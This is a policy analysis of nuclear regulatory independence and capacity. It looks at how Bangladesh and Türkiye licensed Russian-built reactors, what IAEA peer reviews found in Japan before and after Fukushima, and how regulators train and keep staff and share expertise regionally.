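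The best evidence in BAERA's favour is its handling of the soil under the plant, which the project had to strengthen so that the foundations could withstand earthquakes. BAERA called a series of meetings at which several foreign and Bangladeshi experts criticised the proposed method. It then assessed their opinions itself and required the licence holder to prove safety with core samples, soil tests, structural analyses and long-term monitoring. The reviewers called this good performance for a country new to nuclear power. It probably worked because BAERA could compare several opinions, which it cannot do when VO Safety is the only outside reviewer.

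The reviewers also asked how BAERA judges VO Safety's work. BAERA's staff showed them examples but had no written procedure. The IAEA's requirements allow a regulator to take advice from an organisation with conflicting interests if no other is available, provided that the regulator carefully assesses the advice for conflicts. Without a written procedure, nobody outside BAERA can easily tell whether it does so each time.

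Rooppur also affected oversight of the more than 4,800 other facilities that BAERA regulates, including 21 radiotherapy centres. The reviewers found that training concentrated on the power plant, and that inspectors of everything else had no specific training requirements. There was also no national register of workers' radiation doses. A reactor seller has no reason to pay for inspectors of medical sources like the one in Goiânia.

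### Rooppur in late 2026

BAERA licensed the first reactor to operate shortly before fuel loading, according to World Nuclear News' *Operating licence issued for Bangladesh's first nuclear power unit*. Loading ended on 12 May, and the reactor reached its first controlled chain reaction on 11 October.

The next step needed BAERA's clearance. The operating company submitted its test reports on 21 October, according to *Rooppur’s first unit passes physics test, power start-up awaits clearance* (2026), and BAERA gave permission about a week later. Its chairman told Ajker Patrika that there would be another inspection at 300 megawatts, before any electricity went to the grid (*Rooppur Nuclear Power Plant starts generating power*). *Rooppur nuclear plant feeds national grid for first time* (2026) reported that the reactor was connected on 17 November and reached 350 megawatts within half an hour.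 Further trials also need BAERA's approval.

In March, officials hoped for a grid connection by early July. The delay of more than four months is weak evidence about BAERA, because nobody has shown that BAERA caused it. In August, 18 complex tests were still outstanding, according to Prothom Alo's *Rooppur enters final stage of power generation, when will commercial operation begin*. A week is a short time to review test reports, but it may be enough for inspectors who watched the tests. Arab News' *Bangladesh bets on atomic energy as power starts up in first* gives 2027 for full operation of the first reactor and 2028 for the second.

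### Akkuyu

Russia and Türkiye signed their agreement for the Akkuyu nuclear plant, on the Mediterranean coast, in 2010. Under the agreement, Rosatom's Turkish company builds, owns and operates four 1,200-megawatt reactors. Sputnik's *Akkuyu Nuclear Power Plant Commissioning to Begin in December* (2026), from Russian state media, calls Akkuyu the world's first build-own-operate nuclear project.

The agreement lets other investors buy up to 49 percent, so Rosatom would keep control. In November 2026 Rosatom was negotiating with Turkish companies and considering investors from other countries, according to Hür Haber's *Türkiye'nin 70 yıllık hayali gerçeğe dönüşüyor!* (2026, in Turkish). The plant has cost more than the original estimate of $20 billion, and Russia has provided another $9 billion for 2026 and 2027, according to Calea Europeană's *Prima centrală nucleară a Turciei, construită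 de Rusia, se apropie de operaționalizare* (in Romanian).

Unlike Bangladesh, Türkiye is not repaying a construction loan, because Rosatom owns the plant. This takes some pressure off the Turkish regulator, but it also means that the licence holder belongs to a foreign government. Nuclear cooperation was on the agenda when Presidents Erdoğan and Putin met in Kyrgyzstan in 2026, and a serious penalty against the plant could easily be raised at such a meeting.

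Türkiye set up its present regulator, the Nuclear Regulatory Authority (NDK), in 2019. The Official Gazette's *Nuclear Regulation Law* (2022) defines its powers. Parliament adopted the law in March 2022, when the plant was already under construction.

The Turkish regulators learned from a wider range of organisations than BAERA did. From November 2017 to February 2022, the EU paid the German reactor safety organisation GRS to strengthen them in licensing, accident analysis and inspections during manufacturing and construction, according to the European Commission's *Support to the Regulatory Authority of Turkey*. The Turkish government also created a support body for NDK called NÜTED, and in 2022, 132 students were abroad on scholarships to prepare for work at NDK, the IAEA reported. IAEA teams twice reviewed the site's exposure to earthquakes, tsunamis and similar hazards, the second time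 at the regulator's request while it was examining the licence documents, according to Power Technology.

It is less clear how much of the design review the Turkish regulators contracted out, or what Rostechnadzor agreed to provide.

Outsiders still had doubts about NDK's readiness. In 2021 the International Energy Agency, which advises mostly rich countries on energy policy, urged Türkiye to support NDK and NÜTED so they would be fully prepared to finish licensing Akkuyu. It also recommended reviews by outside authorities (Dalton, 2021, *IEA Calls For More Government Support On Akkuyu Nuclear Station Commissioning*). In 2022, IAEA peer reviewers told NDK to improve its regulations.

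NDK took about a year to grant Rosatom's company permission to begin commissioning the second reactor, according to Haber's *Akkuyu Nükleer Güç Santrali'nin 2. Güç Ünitesi için izin verildi* (2026) (in Turkish). The company had applied in May 2025 and submitted more than 22,000 pages. NDK must also approve the work that follows.

The first reactor is late. In June 2026 Rosatom planned to start its "hot tests" in July and load fuel in the autumn, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *Akkuyu NPP’s Unit 1 launch set for fall 2026* (2026). These tests run the plant under normal operating conditions, with an external power source in place of nuclear fuel. In mid-November Rosatom's head, Alexei Likhachev, said the company was still waiting for permission to start them. World Nuclear News' *Akkuyu 1 fuel loading 'could start next month'* (2026) reported that he hoped to load fuel in December, and on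 27 November a Russian deputy prime minister still expected commissioning to begin then.

This may be the closest thing to a public test of NDK's independence. Likhachev said in July that Rosatom was making every effort to speed the project up, but in November the company was waiting for a permit. The regulator may have been holding out for something, or Rosatom may not have finished its own work. Neither seems to have explained the delay.

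### Is the seller's help worth having?

The practical case for this training is that Rostechnadzor oversees the plant on which Rooppur is modelled, and trainees can watch that plant running. Few other regulators could offer this for a Russian reactor. Rosatom also has good reasons to prevent an accident at Akkuyu or Rooppur, since a disaster at either plant would damage its sales everywhere. It owns Akkuyu, and at Rooppur a later protocol lets Bangladesh hire it for long-term help with operation, maintenance and repairs, according to World Nuclear News' *Russia and Bangladesh expand nuclear cooperation*.

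However, a seller can want to avoid a disaster without wanting the regulator to find every fault. Suppose a fault raises the chance of a severe accident from one in a million a year to one in a hundred thousand. The fault will almost certainly never cost the seller anything, but fixing it could delay the reactor's start by months. By Turkish estimates, the four reactors at Akkuyu will produce about 35 billion kilowatt-hours a year, so Rosatom loses the sale of roughly 730 million kilowatt-hours for each month the first one is delayed. A regulator is supposed to take the small chance of an accident more seriously than the company does, and it may not learn to do so from the company's own government.

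The seller also influences what the buyer's regulator regards as normal. Inspectors who have learned Russian rules at a Russian plant will find the next Russian reactor easier to license than a Korean one. Bangladesh has already asked Rosatom for proposals on small and floating nuclear plants. Bangladesh may simply be satisfied with Rosatom, but starting again with another country's rules would be expensive for its regulator.

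There seems to be no public case in which BAERA or NDK rejected something that Russian reviewers had accepted, or let through a serious fault that those reviewers had missed. Either would be a decisive test. The available evidence favours accepting the seller's help and paying someone else to check it. BAERA did its best work when it could compare several experts, and the Emirati regulator used Korea's design review but also hired experienced staff from other countries. India could be a second adviser for Bangladesh, since it has licensed Russian reactors of its own and is already helping BAERA.

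### Who else could pay

The EU's fund for this purpose, the European Instrument for International Nuclear Safety Cooperation, has 300 million euros for 2021 to 2027. That is about 3 percent of the price of Rooppur, and it has to cover many countries. The contractor in Türkiye, GRS, had no reactor to sell, but its project ended more than four years before NDK had to decide whether Akkuyu was fit to start. The EU's project in Ghana ended with important regulations unfinished. Funders tend to support a project for a fixed term, but a regulator most needs a second opinion when the plant is nearly ready.

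The United States also offers grants for nuclear capacity abroad, including a 2026 call for Türkiye. American companies want to sell reactors too, so this money could raise the same problem as Russia's. Türkiye hopes to build eight more reactors and is talking to Canada, China and South Korea as well as Russia. The problem may matter less there, because a regulator trained by several rival sellers can at least compare their advice.

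The World Bank, which like other development banks has no reactors to sell, ended its long refusal to finance nuclear power in June 2025 and signed a partnership agreement with the IAEA. The agreement's announced aims are to build the bank's knowledge of nuclear energy, extend the lives of existing plants and speed up the development of small reactors. They do not include requiring a borrower's regulator to pass a test.

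The bank could refuse to release any money until an IAEA team had reviewed the regulator, the government had published the team's report and the most serious problems had been fixed. That would be much stricter than anything the IAEA can demand for a commercial reactor. But a government with a Russian offer to lend 90 percent of the reactor's price could turn the bank down, so the condition would work only if the bank's loan were clearly the better deal.

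## Peer review of regulators and the case of Japan

A development bank that wanted an outside opinion of a borrower's nuclear regulator could ask the country to host an Integrated Regulatory Review Service (IRRS) mission. In these missions, foreign regulators spend one or two weeks comparing a country's laws and its regulator's work with IAEA safety standards. IRRS teams visited Bangladesh in 2022 and Ghana in 2024.

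The IAEA created the Integrated Regulatory Review Service (IRRS) in 2006 by merging several older reviews. The Model Project's peer reviews had gone to countries that the agency was helping, but the first full IRRS mission went to France, a donor. The United Kingdom had hosted four missions by 2019, according to World Nuclear News' *IAEA completes first full-scope IRRS mission to the UK* (2019). Both donors and recipients therefore undergo peer review as part of the IAEA's safety work.

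Peer review is voluntary for all countries. In the United States, *Integrated Regulatory Review Service Mission Scoping Results and Recommendation* (Gavrilas, 2024) set out options for hosting a mission and asked the heads of the nuclear regulator to approve one.

### From invitation to report

Under the IAEA's *Integrated Regulatory Review Service Guidelines* (2018), a government usually requests a review mission two or three years ahead. The regulator then assesses itself, which can take nine months or longer. It answers questions about whether the country has the necessary rules and applies them, and drafts a plan to fix the weaknesses it finds. The foreign team should get this material at least two months before it travels. As a last resort, the IAEA can postpone the mission if the material is too poor to review.

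The IAEA chooses the team in consultation with the host and tries to avoid conflicts of interest. A senior regulator from another country leads it. The team typically has 12 to 21 experts, none of whom may come from the host country.

At the opening meeting, the leader explains that the mission is not an inspection or an audit. Over the next 9 to 15 days, the reviewers read documents, interview officials and accompany national inspectors to places such as power plants, where they watch the inspectors rather than judge the plant. They prefer to interview the plant's managers without the regulator present, so that the managers can speak freely.

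The reviewers compare notes at a meeting every evening, and the IAEA expects the host's liaison officer to attend. The officer's presence helps catch factual mistakes early, but it must also make it harder for a reviewer to raise a half-formed suspicion about the host.

The team can make a recommendation, make a suggestion or identify a good practice. It makes a recommendation when the country falls short of an IAEA safety requirement, and states what a particular body "should" do about it. It makes a suggestion when a body "should consider" doing something to improve its work, even though the body may already meet the requirements. A good practice is work good enough for other regulators to use as a model. The guidelines require a recommendation for every shortfall the team identifies, so making only a suggestion implies that the country complies on that point.

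The host may correct facts in the draft report but may not change the agreed recommendations. As with the infrastructure reviews for newcomer states, the IAEA publishes the report after 90 days unless the host asks it not to.

### What "closed" means

The host decides whether to act on the findings. It should then invite a follow-up mission within two to four years, and the IAEA recommends a new full review every ten years.

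The follow-up team marks each earlier recommendation or suggestion as open or closed. It can close one if the work is finished, or if there has been progress and the team is confident that the host will finish in time. A high closure rate may therefore include unfinished work. The team also uses the safety standards that applied at the first mission, so a country can have every finding closed and still fall short of newer standards.

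Rich countries also sometimes have unresolved problems at the time of the follow-up mission. The team that returned to the United Kingdom found progress but continuing difficulty in recruiting staff, according to World Nuclear News' *UK strengthens nuclear regulation, IAEA mission finds*.

The IAEA uses the report from a peer review mission to update its profile of the country's radiation safety, and it can consult that profile when the country asks it for a radioactive source. In principle, a bad review could delay a cancer therapy machine for a poor country that relies on the agency, while a rich country that buys its own machines risks only embarrassment.

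### Japan's first review

Japan is a hard test of peer review because its regulators had trained staff, decades of experience and the support of a rich government, so a lack of money would not explain any failure to follow good advice.

The first IRRS mission to Japan lasted six days in June 2007 and covered only nuclear power plants. According to the IAEA's *Integrated Regulatory Review Service (IRRS) to Japan* (2007), the mission had ten foreign experts, led by André-Claude Lacoste, head of the French regulator.

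Three Japanese bodies shared regulatory work. The Nuclear and Industrial Safety Agency (NISA) licensed and inspected the plants. The Nuclear Safety Commission checked NISA's licensing reviews and wrote the guides that NISA used as its criteria. A third organisation carried out some of the inspections. The reviewers found that responsibilities seemed "intertwined" and recommended that Japan clarify the roles of NISA and the commission.

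The reviewers were much gentler about NISA's independence. NISA belonged to the Ministry of Economy, Trade and Industry (METI), which also promoted nuclear power, and the IAEA required a regulator to be effectively independent of any body that did so. The reviewers concluded that NISA met this requirement and only suggested that the law could show its independence more clearly in future. They noted that the law obliged the minister to put safety first if it conflicted with promotion, but this left the decision to the minister, who had the conflict of interest.

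METI also rotated many of NISA's officials through its other departments, typically every two or three years. The reviewers worried that NISA would lose expertise as a result. The rotation could also have weakened NISA's independence, since officials who might soon work on energy elsewhere in the ministry had a reason not to antagonize their future colleagues.

The team was firmer about inspections, recommending that inspectors have the authority to inspect, interview people and ask for documents whenever they wanted. Japanese law let inspectors enter a plant at any time but inspect it only at set times. Outside those times, inspectors sometimes depended on what the reviewers called a "gentlemen's agreement" with the operator.

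The reviewers also noticed that Japan had no legal requirements for accidents more severe than those a plant was designed to withstand. Operators prepared for such accidents voluntarily, and the authorities considered the plants safe enough because of their preventive measures. The reviewers only suggested that NISA continue developing its approach.

The team gave high priority to five matters, which included relations with industry but not inspectors' access or severe accidents. The reviewers had the impression that NISA overruled the operators instead of listening to them, and they encouraged more mutual understanding and respect. They also praised Japan for regularly improving its nuclear laws after incidents. The IAEA recalled this praise after the Fukushima accident, in its *Historical Development of the Governmental, Legal and Regulatory Framework for Nuclear Safety*.

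### What the reviewers missed

Japan did not act on the advice about inspections. Masakazu Shima, a Japanese regulator who assisted a later IAEA team, admitted this in 2016, according to Claims Journal (2016). The government was also slow to invite the reviewers back. The Atomic Energy Society of Japan noted that the 2007 review had been limited in scope and that Japan had still not applied for a follow-up.

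In March 2011 an earthquake and tsunami cut off power to the Fukushima Daiichi plant, and three of its reactors melted down. An IAEA team that visited in May told Japan to preserve regulatory independence and clear roles "in all circumstances". The Japan Times' *Time to give nuke watchdog teeth* (2011) reported that the IAEA had given the same advice in 2007. The 2007 team had given that advice about roles, but it had told Japan that its nuclear regulator, NISA, already complied on independence.

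The commission that Japan's parliament set up to investigate reached a very different conclusion in 2012, blaming the accident on collusion between the government, the regulators and the plant's owner, the Tokyo Electric Power Company (TEPCO). It found that the regulators and TEPCO had known since 2006 that a tsunami reaching the level of the site could cause a total loss of power. NISA had not made TEPCO fix this.

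The foreign team arrived a year after NISA learned of the danger, but its report's chapters on licensing, safety assessment and inspection do not mention tsunamis. The team also worried that NISA was too domineering towards the companies, whereas the parliamentary commission later found that the companies had too much influence over the regulators.

The method is probably part of the explanation. The reviewers started from NISA's self-assessment and spent much of their six days with NISA's staff, who were unlikely to volunteer that they had been lenient with an operator. The laws and organisation charts showed a regulator with a duty to put safety first. To learn how NISA behaved when safety was expensive, the team would have had to follow a few disputed decisions from beginning to end. Reviewers can do this under the current guidelines, which let them examine how a regulator reaches its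 decisions, but it takes time.

The reviewers' positions may also have influenced their findings. Lacoste's agency had hosted the first full mission the year before, and the heads of national regulators meet regularly. A reviewer who writes a harsh report may later have to host the people it criticised. There is no evidence that this softened the 2007 findings, but the risk is a good reason to include some reviewers who do not run regulators.

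Obeying the 2007 report probably would not have prevented the accident. Clearer roles and freer inspections would not by themselves have protected the plant's electrical equipment from seawater. Binding rules on severe accidents might have done so, or at least limited the damage, but the team had made only a suggestion about those. Enforcement could have made Japan follow the good recommendation on inspections that it ignored, but could not have made up for the reviewers' failure to make the recommendation Japan needed most, on independence.

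### The new regulator

Japan replaced NISA and the Nuclear Safety Commission in 2012 with the Nuclear Regulation Authority (NRA), which is attached to the environment ministry. The prime minister appoints its chairman and commissioners with parliament's consent. The founding law bars NRA staff from moving to government bodies that promote nuclear energy, after a five-year transition. This rule addresses the rotation of officials, which the 2007 team had treated mainly as a loss of expertise.

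The second full review took place in January 2016, with 19 experts from 17 countries. They found the NRA independent and transparent, according to the IAEA's *Report of the Integrated Regulatory Review Service (IRRS) Mission to Japan* (2016). Another IAEA team had called NISA effectively independent in 2007, which may be a reason to give this finding less weight. But the evidence was better in 2016, because the NRA was outside METI and was requiring existing reactors to meet new safety rules before they could restart. The ban on its staff moving to promotional bodies was not yet fully in force.

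Philippe Jamet of France, who led the 2016 team, had been an IAEA director in 2007 and had given the closing remarks for that year's mission. The same IAEA official coordinated both missions. Their experience let them see what had changed, but a team with no connection to the 2007 review would have been freer to criticise it.

The 2016 team still found a familiar weakness in the inspections. According to Claims Journal, Jamet told reporters that the system was "very complex and very rigid" and that inspectors should be able to go where they wanted at any time. His team called for changes in the law. It also wanted the NRA to recruit more experienced staff and encourage a questioning attitude towards safety, both internally and in the companies it regulated.

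Japan responded much better to this review. It amended the law, and the NRA redesigned its inspection system to secure inspectors' access and sent some inspectors to the American regulator, according to the industry association JAIF. The IAEA's *Integrated Regulatory Review Service (IRRS) Follow-up Report to Japan* (2020) records that a follow-up team closed 10 of the 13 recommendations and 12 of the 13 suggestions in January 2020, or 85 percent of the findings, although some of the work may still have been in progress.

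The team encouraged the NRA to finish its new management system, strengthen its oversight of radiation protection and improve its emergency arrangements. It also made a new recommendation on protecting workers from radiation and four on transport, which the 2016 mission had not covered.

The recommendation on inspectors' access took almost 13 years to have its effect, and a major accident happened in between. The accident probably did more than the reviewers to persuade Japan's politicians. But by 2016 Japan had a new regulator, the NRA, that wanted stronger powers, and a foreign team's recommendation would have helped it ask for them. Shunichi Tanaka, the NRA's chairman, publicly accepted the criticism of its inspections and staffing.

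### Bangladesh, a poorer host

The 2022 reviewers of Bangladesh's regulator, BAERA, were stricter about independence than the 2007 reviewers of Japan's regulator, NISA. BAERA sat under the science ministry, which was also building Rooppur, much as NISA had sat inside METI, but the 2022 reviewers said this did not meet the IAEA's requirement. Fukushima may have made regulators less willing to trust such arrangements, or it may be easier to criticise a newcomer than a large nuclear country. The first explanation seems more likely, because the IAEA had also been pressing Japan on independence since 2011.

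Under the IAEA's timetable, Bangladesh's follow-up should take place between late 2024 and late 2026. By May 2026, months before the end of that period, BAERA had licensed Rooppur's first reactor to operate and the plant had loaded its fuel. A country could therefore keep to the timetable and still license its reactor before anyone checked whether it had dealt with the findings. For a country building its first plant, it would make more sense to tie the follow-up to the operating licence than to a number of years.

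The findings also differ greatly in how easily BAERA could close them. Within months, it could write the missing procedure for judging advice from its Russian support company. But it needs the government's help to update its regulations, and only the government can move it away from the science ministry. Counting closed findings would give the written procedure the same weight as BAERA's independence.

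Some countries need help setting up a regulator before a full review would be of much use. Since 2015 the IAEA has offered them a separate advisory mission on radiation safety.

### The European duty to invite a review

The EU's nuclear safety directive requires member states to complete a peer review every ten years, according to NucNet's *The key role of the IAEA's Integrated Regulatory Review Service*, and IAEA officials describe the IRRS as the "preferred choice" for it. This requirement is stronger than the one in the Convention on Nuclear Safety, whose parties review one another's written reports but do not have to let foreign regulators observe their work. The European Commission can also take a member state that breaks a directive to the EU's court.

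The main benefit of requiring regular peer reviews is that a government with a weak regulator cannot avoid scrutiny. When reviews are voluntary, the countries with the most to hide have the most reason not to invite reviewers. A regular requirement also makes an invitation less embarrassing, because it no longer suggests that something is wrong.

But a rule that makes a country hold a review does not oblige it to carry out the recommendations. The host can still influence the choice of reviewers, and it may leave a bad finding unaddressed for years. Ten years is also a long time between full reviews. Under a rule like the EU's, the 2007 mission would have satisfied Japan's obligation until 2017, six years after the Fukushima accident.

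## Training regulators, keeping them and sharing expertise

Foreign reviewers can tell a government that its regulator is short of skilled people, as they told the United Kingdom and Japan, but someone else has to train the staff and persuade them to stay. For poorer countries, the IAEA pays for some of the training through its Technical Cooperation Programme. Keeping the trained staff is up to each government, and the agency has little influence over it.

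### Fellowships, visits and courses

Under a fellowship, the agency sends a junior professional abroad to train, usually for a month to a year. According to the IAEA, candidates apply within a particular project, and their national authorities must support the application. A new inspector might spend the fellowship with another country's regulator, accompanying its staff on inspections.

Most fellowships are short. In an IAEA survey of people who trained between 2009 and 2014, 58 percent of respondents had been away for one to three months and another 18 percent for less than a month. About 45 percent had trained on the job, and only 13 percent had studied for a degree. Their most frequent complaint was that the training was too short, and some had run out of time to finish the programme. Two months may be enough to learn how to inspect an X-ray room, but it is hardly enough to learn when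 to doubt a power company's claims. Repeat fellowships help, and 40 percent of respondents had completed more than one.

Senior officials instead go on scientific visits, which typically last a week or two. A head of inspection could visit another country to see how it keeps its register of radioactive sources.

The training best suited to regulators is a postgraduate course in radiation protection and the safety of radiation sources, which lasts about six months. Institutes in several regions teach it to a standard IAEA syllabus. Young graduates begin with radiation physics and the effects of radiation on the body, then study measurement, international standards, licensing, inspection, and the control of exposure in hospitals and industry. They also do practical exercises and a project. Because the syllabus is standard, a regulator that hires someone who took the course in another country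 has a fair idea of what that person knows.

The course also covers teaching, because the agency wants some graduates to train others at home. Training trainers is probably the only affordable way to reach everyone who handles radiation. During the Model Project, the states' own courses reached far more people than the agency's. But the agency has much less control over the quality of courses taught by its former students. *Development of an RCA Regional Profile* (Easey, 2010), a consultant's review of cooperation in Asia and the Pacific, recommended designing regional training materials so that countries could reuse them in their own courses.

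### How many regulators the IAEA trains

The yearly totals in the IAEA's *Technical Cooperation Report for 2024* (2025) cover every field, from crop breeding to reactor safety.

| Year | Fellows and scientific visitors | Training courses | Course participants |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 517 | 32 | 691 |
| 2021 | 743 | 119 | 2,817 |
| 2022 | 1,436 | 161 | 3,072 |
| 2023 | 1,873 | 198 | 3,944 |
| 2024 | 1,783 | 180 | 3,710 |

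The low figures for 2020 and 2021 reflect the pandemic. In 2024 there were 1,098 fellows and 685 scientific visitors.

GAO's 2009 audit gave a figure of about 1,600 fellowships a year, which is hard to compare with these because it probably includes scientific visitors. The IAEA later counted only 3,050 fellows for 2005 to 2008, or about 760 a year. If GAO's figure does include visitors, the combined number of fellows and visitors has grown by about 11 percent. The number of fellows alone has grown by 44 percent, but nearly all of that growth had happened by 2009 to 2014, when the average was 1,073 a year. The agency has gained members since then.

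The number of regulators among the trainees is unclear because the agency's tables sort people by country and sex, not by employer. In the survey of fellows from 2005 to 2008, 15 to 17 percent of respondents named nuclear and radiation safety or nuclear security as their field of training or work. The same share of the 2024 fellows would be about 165 to 185 people, little more than one for each country in the programme. This is a rough estimate of the number of regulators and probably too high, since the field also includes safety staff at hospitals and reactors.

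The share of fellows from Africa, where the Model Project had the least success, rose from 35 percent in 2005–2008 to 54 percent in 2024.

Long academic training is scarcer. If 13 percent of IAEA fellows still study for a degree, about 140 people a year do so across all fields. A Chinese scholarship programme that began in 2017 has supported nearly 400 master's and doctoral students from 37 countries, according to Global Times' *China's atomic energy scholarship supports nuclear talent training for the Global South*. China National Nuclear Corporation, a state company, said that many graduates had gone home to work for regulators, power plants and research institutes, but the article gives no return rate. The company also exports reactors, so a regulator that relies on these graduates could have the same problem as Bangladesh's, whose inspectors learned from the seller's side.

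### Do trained people stay?

At first sight, the agency's surveys suggest that very few fellows use their training to emigrate. When the IAEA surveyed its 2005–2008 fellows in late 2010, 94.7 percent of those who replied had returned to their home countries, and almost 90 percent were still at the institution that had supported their training. The later survey, in 2017, found 91.4 percent living in the country from which they had applied and 88.7 percent working in the same field.

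These figures are almost certainly too optimistic, because fewer than 30 percent of the fellows replied to either survey. The agency contacted people by email, and those who resign from a government office usually lose their work address. In the earlier survey, 469 of 2,669 invitations were undeliverable. If only 70 percent of the fellows who did not reply to the later survey were still in their home countries, the true figure would be about 76 percent instead of 91, which would still be a decent result.

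The surveys also don't measure whether regulators keep the staff they train. An inspector who takes a job at a local power company still lives in the same country and works in the same field, so the move would count as a success in both headline figures from 2017. It may even improve safety, because the company gains someone who understands the rules. But the regulator has to train a new graduate and deal with a former colleague who knows how its inspectors think.

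Staying with the same employer is therefore the better measure. In the 2017 survey, about 8 percent had remained at their home institute for a year or less after the fellowship, and 64 percent for more than four years. Many of the rest may still have been there, because someone who came home in 2014 could not have completed four years by then.

Even modest losses add up in a small organisation. If a regulator has 20 trained inspectors, loses 10 percent of them each year and cannot replace them, it will have about 13 left after four years. At 20 percent a year, it will have about eight. A country can also lose a whole specialty when one person leaves, if, for example, it has only one expert in radiotherapy safety.

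Staff totals are a poor measure of retention. Ghana's regulator grew from 54 people in 2016 to 88 later, but it could have hired 34 people and lost none, or hired 80 and lost 46. Yearly departures and average length of service would be much more informative. The IAEA could ask for both in the safety profiles that states already keep up to date for it, which would take very little extra work.

Governments sometimes cause turnover deliberately, as Japan did by rotating officials out of its nuclear regulator before the Fukushima accident. Those officials stayed in government, so a survey of emigration would have missed the loss of expertise.

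### Pay, fees and bonds

Trained regulators are valuable to the companies they regulate. A late licence can cost a reactor operator millions, so operators have good reason to offer more than a government salary to someone who knows how licence applications are judged. Foreign employers can pay even more. Fellowships introduce people to some of these employers, and 38 percent of respondents to the 2017 survey kept in frequent or regular contact with their hosts. Those contacts are useful to regulators who have technical questions and to those who want to leave for another job.

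The obvious remedy is to pay regulators more. The United Arab Emirates hired experienced foreigners, but a country that cannot afford to do so could create a special pay scale for its own nationals. The finance ministry may resist, because tax inspectors and air traffic controllers can make a similar case for higher pay. The government also has to keep the scale competitive for decades.

Licence fees can fund a regulator without a yearly fight over the budget. Bangladesh's regulator, which gets most of its income this way, had filled most of its posts. That is encouraging, but few licence holders can pay as much as a large new power plant. In a country whose only licence holders are a few public hospitals, the health ministry would in effect be paying the regulator. The fees could also discourage small clinics from registering their machines, which would leave those radiation sources out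 of official records.

Under bonding, a government pays for someone's training, and that person promises to serve for a number of years or repay the cost. The IAEA did not report which fellows had signed such a promise, so its surveys cannot show whether bonding kept anyone in a job. Bonding makes most sense for a degree, which is expensive and easy to price, and little sense for a six-week fellowship. A wealthy employer can pay off the debt, and a bond does nothing about the reason someone wanted to leave. A government that relied on bonding would probably lose people as soon as their term ended, when they had become most useful.

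Some regulators will leave even if they are paid well, so a small country should plan to train replacements continuously. This is much cheaper if it shares courses with its neighbours.

### The four regional agreements

Four agreements organise this sharing within the Technical Cooperation Programme:

- RCA, which covers Asia and the Pacific and dates from 1972.
- ARCAL, for Latin America and the Caribbean, from 1984.
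- AFRA, for Africa, from 1990.
- ARASIA, for Arab states in Asia, from 2002.

All four are still active. The IAEA reports that their national representatives met around its General Conference in September 2026. The agency also held an event there on training leaders for Africa's nuclear programmes.

The agreements cover much more than safety. Members propose regional projects on problems they share, such as air pollution or cancer treatment. Only a handful of the 119 RCA projects Easey analysed dealt with radiation protection. Some of these helped members build the infrastructure for it, some made members' practices more alike, and one prepared them for radiation emergencies.

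Much of the money comes from the Technical Cooperation Fund. According to the IAEA, in 2024 the agency spent or committed 13.8 million euros from the fund on regional projects in Africa, 45 percent of the fund's spending there. It spent or committed 9.9 million euros (34 percent) on regional projects in Asia and the Pacific and 7.5 million euros (36 percent) in Latin America and the Caribbean. These figures may include some regional projects outside the agreements. AFRA also has its own fund for voluntary contributions, according to the IAEA's *Technical Cooperation Report for 2023* (2024). Countries that host training contribute teachers, laboratories and time.

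Regional money can pay for only some kinds of support. In 2009 the agency asked RCA members what they needed, and nine replied. Almost all wanted more training, often through fellowships or scientific visits, and several wanted equipment or spare parts. But Easey notes that the agreed terms of the RCA programme did not cover fellowships, visits, equipment or parts. A regulator could send someone to a regional course, but had to get a fellowship or a new detector through its own country's projects. This division is sensible enough, since an instrument can only be in one country at a time, but it means that regional projects can only supplement national ones.

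### Centres that serve their neighbours

Each region relies on designated centres, institutes that members recognise as good enough to train or help their neighbours. A centre may teach a course, calibrate another country's instruments or analyse its samples. RCA calls its centres Regional Resource Units, and Easey recommended more planned use of them for members with few facilities.

According to the agency's 2024 figures, which cover all fields, African institutes hosted 418 fellows and scientific visitors while African countries sent 699, so at least two-fifths of those sent must have trained outside the continent. Latin America hosted 101 and sent 211. It relies more on group courses and held 38, including eight in Argentina and five in Brazil.

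Hosting is also concentrated in a few countries. Morocco, South Africa and Ghana received 57 percent of the fellows and visitors who trained in Africa. This concentration is efficient because a well-equipped institute can serve many countries that have too few trainees to fill a class themselves, but it also makes the region vulnerable to a budget cut or political crisis in one of the host countries.

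In 2024, Ghana hosted 62 fellows and visitors and 67 course participants, and sent 23 fellows and visitors and 59 course participants abroad. It has taught the postgraduate course in radiation protection to students from other African countries, even though its own nuclear regulations were unfinished. A university can teach licensing well without being able to get a regulation through the ministries, and students from neighbouring countries can apply what they learned when they return home.

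The programme also draws many of its teachers from the regions it serves. In 2024, 1,864 people worked as experts or lecturers, and just over half came from Africa, Asia and the Pacific, or Latin America. Kenya supplied 25 people for 55 assignments, and Cuba supplied 36 for 78. Some of them were probably the agency's own staff. The others had to leave a job at home for each assignment, and a regulator with ten inspectors can do noticeably less while its best one is away teaching. But the assignments may also help the regulator keep that inspector, by offering travel and professional standing on top of the salary.

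### Forums of regulators

The representatives who run the four agreements often come from atomic energy commissions, which also promote nuclear technology. Regulators have therefore set up their own forums, including the Forum of Nuclear Regulatory Bodies in Africa, the Arab Network of Nuclear Regulators and an Ibero-American forum for regulators from Latin America and Spain.

A forum lets regulators discuss problems they might not raise in front of the people they regulate. One regulator can ask another how it dealt with a mining company that works in both countries, or warn it that a missing radioactive source may have crossed the border. These conversations are far easier between people who already know each other, so high staff turnover hinders them too.

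Regulators in the Ibero-American forum have also developed tools that members can use directly: a method for finding the points at which a radiotherapy treatment could go wrong, and software for applying it. Any one country's regulator would have struggled to justify the cost alone, but sharing the work made sense because a hospital in Peru needs much the same analysis as one in Uruguay.

A forum is less useful when all its members lack the same skill. Spain can bring its experience of regulating working power reactors to the Ibero-American group. African regulators preparing for their first reactors can turn to South Africa, which has the continent's only operating nuclear power plant, but its regulator cannot advise them all at once.

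### What neighbours can and cannot share

Laboratories are the easiest resource for countries to share. A country with 300 radiation workers has little need for its own laboratory to read their dose badges, since it can post the badges to a neighbour. Countries can also share courses, textbooks and reviewers. But each country still needs someone at home to read the results and act on them, because a neighbour's laboratory that finds a dangerous dose cannot send the worker home or stop the hospital from using the machine.

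Regulators can use some of each other's technical assessments, as the Emirati regulator did with South Korea's design review. But each regulator still has to decide for itself whether the assessment is good enough for its own site, because earthquake risk, the grid, the emergency services and the operator's competence differ from place to place.

Licensing decisions are usually national because the power to make them comes from national law, but this is largely a political choice. Under the international rules for transporting radioactive material, many countries already accept certain package designs that only the country of origin has approved. This works because the package is the same everywhere and the countries apply the same standard to it. A cobalt therapy machine resembles these packages more than a power reactor does, so neighbouring countries could plausibly accept each other's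 approval of the machine's design while still licensing each hospital that wants to use one.

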